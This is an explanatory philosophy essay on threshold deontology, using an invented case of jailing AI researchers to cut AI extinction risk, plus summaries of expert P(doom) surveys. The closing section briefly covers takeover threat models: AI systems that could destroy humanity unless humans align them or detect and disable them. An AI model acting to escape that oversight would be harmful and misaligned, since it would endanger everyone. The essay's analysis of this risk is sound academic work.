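# Threshold deontology and small reductions in the probability of AI extinction

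## What is threshold deontology, and how does AI extinction risk test it?

Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, is the view that the moral rules against torturing, killing or imprisoning the innocent bind us even when breaking them would do more good than harm. On this view, a rule gives way only when breaking it would avert a great enough harm. The amount of averted harm at which a rule gives way is its threshold.

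Philosophers have mostly explained threshold deontology with emergencies in which everyone knows that either one person will suffer or a great many will die. Human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) would be a larger disaster than the ones in these examples, but any single measure against it might lower its probability by only a fraction of a percentage point. Some people think that advanced AI could end humanity and that preventing this matters more than almost anything else, while others give priority to the rights of people whom AI, or the attempts to control it, affect now.

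### Constraints, rights and consequences

Deontologists think that the rightness of an act depends on more than its results. In the simplest form of consequentialism, the main rival view, the right act is always the one that brings about the most good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the difference with a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others dying of organ failure. If the killing has no further effects, a simple consequentialist has to approve of it, since five people live and one dies. Most people find that conclusion appalling, and deontologists think they are right to.

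A constraint is a moral rule against doing a certain kind of act to someone, even when doing it would have better results. Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) gives a case that shows how strong such a rule is. A villain will kill five people unless you kill Charles. If you kill him, four more people will survive and there will be four fewer killings. Thomson still thinks you may not do it. The constraint therefore forbids each person to kill, even when doing so would reduce the total number of killings.

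A constraint on how we may treat someone can also be described as that person's right. In another of Thomson's examples, Bert owns an aspirin tablet and does not want Alfred to have it. Alfred has a headache, so there might be more good in the world if he took the tablet. That alone does not justify giving it to him, because the tablet is Bert's.

Rights differ in strength, and acting against one is not always wrong. In Thomson's terms, you infringe a right whenever you act against it, and you violate it only if doing so is wrong. In her example, a child will die without a certain drug, and the only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch. You are out of town and nobody can reach you. If the neighbours break open the box and give the child the drug, they infringe your property rights but do not violate them, because the child's need overrides those rights.

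Some philosophers say that you had no right in such an emergency, so the neighbours infringed nothing. On their account, every right comes with a long list of built-in exceptions. Thomson replies that the neighbours would have to offer to pay for at least some of the cost of the box and the drug, and it is hard to see why they would owe you anything if you had no right to begin with. Similarly, even if a government could justify jailing innocent people to prevent a catastrophe, it would still have acted against their rights, and on Thomson's account it would owe them something afterwards.

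If the neighbours in the drug case could save the child only by killing you, Thomson says, they would have to let the child die. Your right not to be killed is far more stringent than your right to a box, meaning that it takes much more to override it. Absolutists and threshold deontologists disagree about whether high enough stakes could override it.

### The hidden nuclear device

Discussions of that dispute usually start with a story about a bomb. In the familiar version, which Scheppele (2010) describes in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, a terrorist has planted a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will go off within hours, and you have captured him. Do you torture him to find out how to defuse it and save millions of people? In this version, many people will think that the captive has lost some of his claim to protection by planting the bomb.

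The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a harder version, in which the person tortured is innocent. Someone has hidden a nuclear device, and only torturing this person will stop it from killing others who are just as innocent. Their number ranges from ten to a million, depending on how the case is told. The victim might be the bomber's child, for instance, and the bomber will talk only to spare the child. Since the victim neither deserves torture nor did anything to bring it on, if torture is permissible here, it must be because of the number of lives saved.

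Absolutists answer that torturing the child is not permissible, because they hold that some constraints may never be broken, whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which applies almost literally to human extinction. More recently, the philosopher Alan Gewirth held that at least one right is absolute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights. This is everyone's right not to be made the victim of a homicidal project. An absolutist can think that the deaths from the bomb matter and still deny that preventing them makes it right to torture the child.

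Threshold deontologists answer that it depends on the numbers. In the encyclopedia's illustration, a person may not torture one innocent to save two others but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies somewhere between. The legal philosopher Michael Moore took this position in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989). The article concerns a dispute over an Israeli commission's conclusion that the country's General Security Service had used methods of interrogating terrorist suspects that were "largely to be defended, both morally and legally". Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes Moore as holding that some acts are wrong although they produce more good than bad, but become permissible, and perhaps even mandatory, if the balance of good is large enough. Alexander adds that this applies especially when the act averts something horrible rather than making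 already comfortable people better off.

In *Deontology*, Rawling explains the disagreement by how strong our reasons are. For an absolutist, your reason not to kill an innocent person is infinitely strong, so no finite amount of good can outweigh it. For a threshold deontologist, the reason is very strong but finite. Critics object that this makes the threshold view sound close to consequentialism, and that nobody can say why the threshold lies at one number and not another. The two views still differ in a wide range of cases. A simple consequentialist would approve of killing one person to save two, whereas threshold deontologists usually set the threshold so high that in ordinary life they agree with the absolutists.

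Deontologists have given other answers to the bomb case. Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person would not even consider breaking the rule. Bernard Williams thought that such situations lie beyond morality and that we simply act in them. Some philosophers call the torture wrong but praise the torturer, and others concede that morality forbids it but hold that there is most reason, all things considered, to go ahead. The encyclopedia's entry treats all four answers as evasions and presents only absolutism and the threshold view as very plausible. Moore is one of the entry's two authors, so this verdict is not neutral, but none of the four answers gives much help to the person who has to decide.

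Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is among the best-known defences of rights, asked in a footnote whether constraints are absolute or whether people may break them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He left the question open and, as Thomson notes with some impatience, said that he hoped largely to avoid it. The question is awkward for his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces his belief in constraints to the thought that people lead separate lives, so a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to someone else. If gains to five people do not make up for one person's loss, it is not obvious why gains to five million would.

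### Percentage points and expected value

In the bomb story, we know that torture will work. We need two calculations to describe cases where an act only changes the odds.

If a risk falls from 10% to 9.9%, it has fallen by 0.1 percentage points, which is 1 percent of the original risk. A phrase such as "a 1% reduction in extinction risk" could therefore mean either a fall from 10% to 9.9% or a fall from 10% to 9%, which is ten times as large. Percentage points measure the difference an act makes to the probability of the disaster, here called the probability shift. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% is also a shift of 0.1 percentage points, although it halves the risk.

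The expected value of an uncertain prospect is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that a bomb will kill 1,000 people unless someone stops it, and that a plan for stopping it has a 50% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is 500 (0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0). This figure is an average weighted by probability, and the plan will actually save either all 1,000 people or none.

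### The detention case

Suppose that the probability of human extinction from AI is 10.0%, and that a government can reduce it to 9.9% by jailing 1,000 innocent researchers for a year without their consent. Perhaps the pause in their work would give others time to make AI systems safer. Suppose too that no milder measure would reduce the risk as much. May the government jail them?

In a variant of the case, the government achieves the same shift by killing one innocent person. Both cases and their numbers are invented. Nobody can measure the probability of AI extinction to a tenth of a percentage point, and estimates vary widely.

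The two versions involve different rights. Detention seriously harms each researcher, but it ends, and the government can compensate them afterwards. The total of 1,000 years of lost liberty also comes from adding up different people's losses, which some deontologists refuse to do. In the killing version, a single person bears the whole harm, so there is nothing to add up on the victim's side, and the victim cannot be compensated. A threshold deontologist could consistently accept the detention and reject the killing, or reject both.

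| | Nuclear device | Detention case | Killing variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain harm | Torture of one innocent person | A year in jail for 1,000 innocent people | Death of one innocent person |
| Disaster | Up to a million deaths | Human extinction | Human extinction |
| Probability if nobody acts | Close to 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Probability after the act | Close to 0% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The important difference is in the bottom two rows. In the bomb story, the torture turns a near-certain disaster into a near-certain escape. The detention changes much less. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 100 end in extinction without the detention and 99 with it. If we assume that the detention never causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, then humanity survives in 900 futures whether or not the researchers are jailed, dies out in 99 either way, and is saved by the detention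 in one. The researchers lose their year in all 1,000. Afterwards, people would be unlikely to find out which kind of future they were in, whereas a defused bomb is evidence that there was a disaster to prevent.

So there is a 99.9% chance that the detention makes no difference to whether humanity survives. But with a world population of roughly eight billion, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves about eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. That is more than the million in the largest version of the bomb story. The case for jailing the researchers therefore looks stronger than the case for torturing the bomber's child if we measure by expected lives, but far weaker if we measure by the chance that the act helps anybody at all. The rule that a right gives way "when enough lives are at stake" does not settle which measure to use.

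Spector (2016), in *Decisional Nonconsequentialism and the Risk Sensitivity of Obligation*, observes that a good deal of nonconsequentialist moral philosophy assumes that people know exactly what their options will bring about. When this assumption fails, consequentialists can use expected utility, but deontologists have no ready-made equivalent. Deontologists have begun to work on the problem, but they often focus on uncertainty about whether an act will break a constraint at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mining company that wants to detonate dynamite when there is some chance that the blast will throw a man into the path of a runaway trolley, where his body would stop it from killing five others. In the detention case, the government will certainly infringe the rights of 1,000 people, and the uncertainty is about whether doing so will save anyone.

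## What sets the point at which a right gives way?

A threshold is easier to understand if we first leave out uncertainty. Suppose the government knows exactly how many lives it will save by jailing the researchers. How many would be enough to justify jailing them?

Philosophers who discuss thresholds seldom commit to a number, and the three given here are only illustrations. Thomas Nagel gives the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to justify killing one, as Cook (2017) notes in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*. Alexander assumes, for the sake of argument, that at least 100 lives must be at stake before anyone may torture an innocent person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 1,000.

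### Fixed and sliding thresholds

The philosopher Samantha Brennan argues that the more serious a right is, the more must be at stake before anyone may infringe it. A threshold that rises in this way is called a sliding threshold. She supports her view by comparing killing someone with punching someone on the nose. A fixed threshold is the same for every right, so if killing had to save 1,000 lives to be justified, the punch would too, and few people would accept that.

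Suppose that killing one person becomes permissible once it saves 1,000 people, that a year in jail is one-fiftieth as serious as death, and that the threshold rises in proportion to seriousness. The government may then jail one researcher for a year to save 20 people. These figures are invented, but anyone who believes in a sliding threshold needs some way to compare how serious different wrongs are.

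Cook treats a constraint's stringency as intrinsic to it, so we judge how stringent the constraint is before asking what would override it. Stringency can't come from the threshold itself. If killing someone were fifty times as serious as jailing someone for a year only because it took fifty times as many lives to justify it, the sliding scale would explain nothing.

### Difference and ratio

When an act has several victims, we also need a way to compare the lives saved with the lives lost, such as their difference or their ratio. The table compares two rules. Under the first, an act must save at least 1,000 more people than it kills. Under the second, it must save at least 1,000 people for each person it kills.

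| People killed | Lives the act must save (difference of 1,000) | Lives the act must save (ratio of 1,000 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 million | 10,001,000 | 10 billion |

The two rules almost agree about killing one person, the case philosophers usually discuss, but they differ more as the number of victims grows. With a difference threshold, each victim gets less protection the more victims there are, until someone may kill 10 million people to save only slightly more than 10 million. A ratio threshold protects each victim equally, but killing 10 million people would be permissible only if it saved more lives than there are people on Earth.

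The choice also matters for the detention case. On the assumptions above, 1,000 years in jail are as bad as 20 deaths, and the required margin for jailing people is 20 lives. The detention would have to save 40 people under a sliding difference threshold and 20,000 under a ratio threshold. If it were certain to prevent extinction, it would save about eight billion people, far more than either threshold requires.

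Both calculations add up the losses of different victims. Alexander raises a puzzle about this, which Cook quotes. A terrorist has hidden a bomb and 100 hostages. The threshold for torturing one innocent person is 100 lives, so the police may torture one person to save the hostages, but not two. They hold the terrorist's innocent brother and sister, and they torture both because they don't know whether torturing one will be enough to make him talk. Have the police violated the rights of both siblings or of only one, and if only one, which? The same question would arise if the detention saved 10,000 people. At 20 lives per researcher, the government could jail 500 of them but not all 1,000. It seems more natural to say that all 1,000 have a complaint than to look for the 500 whose rights the government violated, since nothing sets any of them apart.

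### Can a formula capture a constraint?

Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, try to make this kind of reasoning precise enough for lawyers and policymakers. A policy passes standard cost-benefit analysis if its benefits are greater than its costs, whoever bears them. Zamir and Medina keep the method but add moral constraints, using what they call threshold functions. A threshold function determines whether an act that infringes a constraint is permissible, given the act's benefits and harms.

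A simple function of this kind, which is not taken from their book, is T = B − (K + mC). The act is permissible if T is zero or more. The terms stand for the following:

- B is the harm the act averts, leaving out any harm too minor or too remote to count against the right.
- C is the harm to the people whose rights the act infringes.
- K is a fixed amount of good that the act must produce however small the harm to the victims is.
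- m is the extra weight on harm to the victims.

If K is 1,000 and m is 1, this is the difference threshold in the table. If K is 0 and m is 1,000, it is the ratio threshold. A sliding threshold uses larger values of K or m for more serious wrongs. Zamir and Medina discuss which benefits and costs are relevant, and what size and shape a threshold should have, in areas from contract law to the fight against terrorism. For terrorism, they also consider how much the person harmed is to blame, but this matters little for the researchers, who are innocent.

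Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that mathematical functions are the right way to think about constraints. Our moral judgments may jump where a function would change smoothly. For example, we might feel that we should kill ten innocent people only if this would save 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But suppose that an atomic bomb would kill 10 million innocent people and thereby save the whole human race of seven billion. The ratio is only 700 to 1, so a rule requiring 1,000 to 1 would forbid using the bomb and let humanity die out. Wonnell thinks the two cases are morally separate and that no linear rule will fit both.

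His example is a good objection to a pure ratio, but a formula with two terms can fit both judgments. If K is 5,000 and m is 500, killing ten people requires saving 10,000, and killing 10 million requires saving a little over five billion. But nobody has a reason for choosing those values except that they give the answers we wanted. With enough terms, a formula could fit almost any list of judgments without explaining any of them.

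Wonnell also asks whether a formula can describe what following a moral rule is like. Most people who refuse to kill an innocent person haven't first checked that the benefits of killing are too small to justify it. Cook agrees that in ordinary life we keep to constraints largely automatically, and he thinks a threshold deontologist needs to deliberate about consequences only when those consequences are near or beyond the threshold. If so, a formula could still correctly specify which acts are permissible, even though hardly anybody should routinely consult it.

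Wonnell's remaining worry is that officials can use the theory to defend policies they already favour, because they have a great deal of freedom in deciding which acts fall under a constraint and when it gives way. A government that wanted to jail the researchers could choose a low value for m, or count more kinds of benefit in B. But it would have the same freedom without a formula, and a published formula would at least let other people see which numbers it had chosen.

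### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Alexander asks whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives saved, 20, 200 or 2,000, and why. Ellis (1992) develops this question in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* with a case in which terrorists will kill their hostages unless you murder an innocent person. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one hostage, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, in which the hostages fill a hijacked plane. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so there seems to be a number in between at which the murder becomes right. But nobody can give a reason for putting that number at 57 rather than 56, and the difference between right and wrong surely can't be arbitrary.

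Ellis thinks the problem arises because deontologists try to weigh two things that have no common measure. On their view, murder is wrong in itself, while the reason to save the hostages comes from the goal of reducing harm. He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. Speed limits exist to prevent deaths and injuries, so we can compare the danger from speeding with the danger to the patient, even if we disagree about which is greater. A deontologist can't explain the wrongness of murder by its tendency to cause deaths, and so has no shared aim by which to weigh it against saving the hostages.

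Ellis thinks it doesn't help to say that a wise person will use judgement. Judgement has to be based on facts, and he can't see what further facts about Act 27 would show that it was the first permissible act.

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore argues that the more stringent obligation takes priority both below and above the threshold. In ordinary cases, below the threshold, that is the deontological obligation. For Moore, the threshold is the point at which the obligation to prevent harm becomes the more stringent one. He is replying to Alexander, whose complaint, as Moore describes it, is that thresholds are ad hoc additions to deontology, which its defenders make only to escape counterexamples. Moore thinks this looks plausible only because people haven't asked how deontological obligations defeat consequentialist considerations below the threshold.

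Moore accepts that "stringency" needs an explanation that doesn't take the answer for granted. Until someone provides one, his account makes thresholds look less ad hoc but does not locate them. But it does show how much Ellis's argument would rule out if it were sound. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You should keep the promise even if a stranger would get slightly more pleasure from your company, but you should break it to save the stranger's life. If keeping promises matters for its own sake, we have no common measure in this case either, yet few people doubt that some benefits are too small to justify breaking the promise and others are large enough.

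Ellis would probably be untroubled by this, because he wants to give up the idea that acts are wrong in themselves. He suggests modelling this part of morality on the law, where a law's aims set a rough range and lawmakers can pick a number within it arbitrarily. He thinks this would let us keep a position between absolutism and consequentialism. A deontologist would find this proposal hard to accept, since the wrongness of murder would then depend on the purpose of the rule against it.

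#### Finding the threshold in common intuitions

Cook agrees with Ellis that the two kinds of consideration have no common scale, but he denies that this makes thresholds arbitrary. He takes threshold deontology to be a theory of common-sense morality, so he would look for thresholds in people's considered judgments. Researchers would present people with many hypothetical cases and ask in which of them someone may infringe a right. The threshold would be where the group, on average, puts it. Cook expects thresholds to differ between cultures, and he doubts that any one culture is closer to the moral truth.

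Alexander says that even if almost everyone settled on 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that should decide the matter. Cook replies that none is needed, because the theory is only meant to organise people's intuitions. Ellis objects that a person must be able to criticise the group's morality "at the deepest level". Cook answers that people can reflect, argue and change their minds, and that the threshold will then move.

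This answer does not fully meet the objection. Someone who thinks the group's threshold is too low means that it is wrong now, not only that it will be wrong once enough people agree. In the detention case, if the public became more frightened of AI and more willing to jail researchers, then on Cook's view the researchers' rights would give way more easily, although nothing about the researchers or the danger had changed. Cook also leaves absolutists and strict consequentialists out of the average, on the grounds that their intuitions are contrary to common sense, but once everyone who rejects thresholds is excluded, it is unsurprising that the remaining people accept them.

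His proposal is more convincing if we treat people's judgments as evidence of where a threshold lies rather than as what sets it. Broad agreement that saving three people is not enough to override a right, and that saving a million is, would then give us some reason to believe both claims, without committing us to placing the threshold at the average of people's judgments.

#### Does vagueness matter?

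Many deontologists would say that Ellis is wrong to look for an exact number. No particular number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but some people are certainly bald and others certainly aren't. Similarly, perhaps Act 1 is clearly wrong, Act 400 is clearly right, and many of the acts in between are neither clearly wrong nor clearly right.

Ellis allows that this may remove the sharp cutoff. But he thinks the threshold would still be arbitrary, because a deontologist has no more reason to put the vague range between 50 and 60 than between 7 and 20. People agree on roughly where red turns into orange, and their agreement settles how to use the words. He does not think agreement could settle a moral question in the same way.

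He is right that calling a threshold vague does not explain where it is. But the lack of an exact number is not a serious defect in itself, since most of our moral and practical concepts lack exact boundaries, and the theory can give clear answers in clear cases. The theory does lack a justification for the range, and this matters most when a case falls within it. An official deciding whether to jail the researchers to save 500 people would get little help from the theory. But if jailing them were certain to save everyone on Earth, the official would not need to know whether the range began at 40 or at 20,000.

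### One life short of the threshold

Alexander also has objections that do not depend on where the threshold is. In one of his cases, which Cook quotes, a terrorist has hidden a bomb and 99 hostages. The police have the terrorist's innocent mother and know that he will talk if they torture her, but the threshold for torture is 100 lives. A man in a wheelchair is close enough to the bomb that the blast may injure him, but far enough away to survive. The police trick him into moving closer, so that he cannot get away in time. With 100 lives now at stake, the police torture the mother, the terrorist reveals where the bomb is, and everyone survives.

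The man in the wheelchair may even be better off, because he is no longer at risk of injury. He might have agreed to help if the police had asked. But Alexander thinks a threshold deontologist can't allow people to make torture permissible by volunteering to be in danger. So, oddly, the police can reach the threshold only by deceiving him.

Cook replies that the police wronged the man by using him as a means to torturing someone else. He also points out that the trick did not save 100 people from death, since without it 99 would have died and one would probably have been injured. Cook still accepts that, once the man is in danger, the police may torture the mother. That seems unfair to her, since she loses her protection through a wrong the police did to somebody else. A threshold deontologist could instead refuse to count dangers that people create in order to reach the threshold. The police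 would then still be one life short, but this means ignoring a man who will die just as surely as the hostages if the bomb goes off.

If the threshold is vague, the case loses some of its force, because one extra person would not turn a clearly wrong act into a clearly permissible one. The case would still have some force, because the police could make that difference by luring a crowd.

In another version, the terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police start torturing his mother, and he reveals the location of one hostage. Only 99 people are now in danger. If that means the police must stop, they will have tortured someone to save one life, which the threshold was supposed to forbid. Cook answers that they should carry on, because the torture is justified throughout by the fact that it will save all 100. He accepts that this holds even when only one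 hostage is left. But if the terrorist was always going to stop talking after revealing fifty locations, the torture was never permissible.

Cook's answer avoids the paradox by judging the torture as one long act. But it treats two groups of police differently even when each can now save exactly one person. The first group may continue torturing the mother to save their last hostage, while a second group, who have only ever had one hostage to save, may not torture anyone. The 99 people who are already safe gain nothing from further torture, so it is hard to see why they should count in favour of it.

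### Which harms count against a right?

So far, every life saved has counted towards the threshold. Lesser harms are more difficult. Could someone kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough number of headaches? Brennan thinks not, and as Cook explains, her account of thresholds has three requirements:

- The total harm averted must be large enough to justify infringing the right.
- Each person whose benefit counts towards the total must have at least a certain minimum at stake.
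- At least one of the people who benefit must have as much at stake as the person whose right is infringed.

The headaches fail the second requirement, so they count for nothing, no matter how many there are. The third requirement excludes even some substantial benefits. Suppose that a million people will each lose a thumb unless you cut off one person's arm, and that losing an arm is worse than losing a thumb. On Brennan's account, you may not cut off the arm, because none of the million has as much to lose as your victim.

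Cook rejects both limits. He thinks that preventing a million headaches is always some reason for an act, even if far too weak to justify killing anyone. He also finds it strange that a million thumbs could not justify taking the arm on their own but could help to justify it once another person's arm is also at stake.

The jump in the thumb case is hard to explain, but Cook's argument about headaches proves less than he needs. Something can be a reason to act without counting towards overriding a right. Suppose the threshold for killing is 50 lives, and killing one person would save 49 others and prevent a million headaches. If headaches count towards the threshold, enough of them could make up for the missing life, and someone would then die who would have been safe if nobody had had a headache. Brennan's minimum rules this out. A similar idea appears in more recent work on whether to add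 up different people's claims. In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) discuss the view that we should sometimes satisfy the largest total of competing claims, depending on how strong the claims are.

Thomson sets a stricter limit in her later book *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She holds that we may not override someone's right by adding together the gains of different people. At least one person must gain enough to justify the infringement on their own. Killing one person to save others seems to fail this test however many are saved, because none of them would gain more than the victim would lose. Jailing a researcher for a year to save someone's life could pass, because death is so much worse than a year in jail.

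Suppose extinction were certain unless the government acted, and its act were certain to prevent it. Brennan's second and third requirements would then be easy to meet, both in the detention case and in the variant where the government kills one person. The act would save every person alive from death. On Thomson's account, the detention might be permissible, but the killing would not be, however large the catastrophe.

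### Permission, requirement and what the victim is owed

Crossing a threshold might require the government to infringe a right, or only permit it to. Cook thinks both are possible at different levels of harm. He suggests that in Ellis's series, committing the murder might be wrong in Acts 1 to 49, permissible but not required in Acts 50 to 100, and required in every act after that.

Cook explains the middle range by saying that the two options are equally wrong throughout it. This can't be quite right. If murdering one person is exactly as wrong as letting 50 die, then it should be less wrong than letting 51 die, and the range would shrink to a single point. He would do better to say that the two wrongs are only roughly comparable, so that one more death doesn't always settle which is worse.

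Another explanation of the range relies on options, which are permissions not to do what would have the best results. Many deontologists believe that people have them. For example, a parent may save their own child instead of two strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that options plausibly have thresholds too, so we lose the permission when enough is at stake. You might then be allowed to torture someone to save 1,000 people but also be allowed to refuse, because becoming a torturer is a lot to ask of anyone. If a million lives were at stake, you might no longer be allowed to refuse.

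It is less clear that a government has any such permission. According to Wonnell, who disagrees with them, Zamir and Medina conclude that constraints apply to public decisions but options do not. If they are right, a government that may jail the researchers must do so whenever this is the best thing it can do, though the official who has to sign the order might still be free to resign.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether, once a threshold has been crossed, we should reason like ordinary consequentialists or continue to give extra weight to the harm we do ourselves. Suppose that jailing 1,000 researchers for a year is already justified, and that jailing another 40 would save one more life. If a year in jail is one-fiftieth as bad as death, the extra detentions are as bad as 0.8 deaths, so an ordinary consequentialist would approve. If a ratio threshold of 1,000 to 1 still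 applied to each additional detention, jailing the 40 would have to save 800 more lives. Threshold deontologists who care about rights for their own sake have good reason to keep giving extra weight to the harm we do, since the 40 researchers have the same rights as the first 1,000.

Cook thinks an infringement remains wrong in one respect even when it is right overall. Someone who tortures one innocent person to save a city from torture should apologise or make amends to that person. Like the neighbours in Thomson's drug case, the government would therefore owe something to the people it had wronged, and should release the researchers early if their detention stopped being necessary.

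## How much can one action change the probability of AI extinction?

The detention case assumes that jailing the researchers lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who argued this way for a real policy would have to estimate the reduction, usually by multiplying the probability of extinction if nobody acts by the share of it that the act removes. The detention removes 1% of a 10% risk. If the risk were 0.1%, removing the same share would lower it by only 0.001 percentage points.

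### How likely is AI extinction?

The newest forecasts are about catastrophes short of extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A sudden extinction would also kill more than 10% of people, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on the experts' probability of extinction than to an estimate of it.

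Another 2026 study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But according to *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, an announcement of the results, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. An accident that killed nobody could count because of its financial losses, so the results are weak evidence about the probability of extinction.

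*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey that mentions extinction directly. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each answered one of three versions of a question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

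The version with the higher median covered only disasters caused by humans being unable to control AI. These are a subset of the disasters covered by the most general version, so they can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently moved the median by as much as 5 points.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%, which is evidence against the suspicion that the roughly 15% of people who agreed to take part were mostly those already worried about AI. She accepts that experts give inconsistent answers when the question is worded differently, and that many respondents may have had disempowerment in mind rather than literal extinction. She also discusses an earlier study in which one group's estimates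 of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace thinks it is too early to rely on this result, since she knows of only one study that has found it.

Forecasters who have argued at length still disagree about the risk from AI. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and experts, which counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the probability of an AI existential catastrophe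 by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An act that removed 1% of the risk would lower the probability by 0.2 percentage points on the worried group's estimate and by 0.0012 percentage points on the sceptics'.

### Survival stories

Another approach is to break the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

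- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- Oversight: some systems would destroy us, but we can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and his co-authors calculate the probability of this, often called P(doom), by multiplying the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed gets a P(doom) of 6.25% (0.5⁴). A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets about 66% (0.9⁴), and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01% (0.1⁴).

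Cappelen and colleagues think the challenges facing each story make the optimist's numbers unreasonable, and that P(doom) is probably at least 5%. Their "doom" is broader than extinction this century, since it includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years. The result also depends on the number of stories. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance of working would lower 6.25% to about 3.1%. They acknowledge there may be other survival stories but leave it to the reader to add them.

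We can use the model to estimate how much one act could change P(doom). Suppose that new research raises the chance that alignment works by one percentage point. For the person who gives every story 50%, P(doom) falls by 0.125 points, from 6.25% to 6.125%. It falls by about 0.73 points for the pessimist and 0.001 points for the optimist. The reduction is over 700 times larger for the pessimist because the research matters only if the other three safeguards fail, which the pessimist considers much more likely.

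Vredenburgh's reply, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the model may overlook dangers that build up gradually. Banks can run down their reserves for years until an ordinary shock brings down the whole system. Similarly, widespread use of AI in politics, the economy and the military could make society fragile even if no single AI system ever became extremely powerful. In that case, a technical plateau would not be enough to save us.

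Vredenburgh also points out that each decision to build or deploy a slightly more advanced system may add very little risk, even if together they add a great deal. So how much one act changes the probability depends on what we count as one act. If the 0.1 points in the detention case came equally from all 1,000 researchers, jailing any one of them would change the probability by 0.0001 points.

### What does a given effort achieve?

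Researchers have published far fewer estimates of the share of AI risk that an effort would remove than of the risk itself. The best-known estimate of this share is in Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), which argues that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative because expert estimates tend to fall between 1% and 10%. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of this risk, lowering the probability of such a catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points.

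The 0.1% risk has some support from surveys, but the 1% reduction is their own judgement. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Removing 1% of a 10% risk would produce exactly the shift in the detention case, but nothing shows that $1 billion would remove the same share of a much larger risk.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending on asteroids and pandemics reduces the probability of extinction by less than spending on AI, but they have stronger evidence for these estimates. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012, tracked over 90% of the asteroids near Earth that are at least a kilometre across. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but Greaves and MacAskill still have to assume that an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction and that a warning would remove 5%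 of that risk. The resulting reduction is about 0.00000004 percentage points. For pandemics, they use an estimate that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would remove at least 1% of an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 22,000, a reduction of about 0.00005 percentage points.

The two 2026 studies give some idea of what much broader changes might do. In the MIT study, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5 when the experts assumed that the world adopts pragmatic safeguards. Again, the experts were judging catastrophes in general and the combined effect of many measures.

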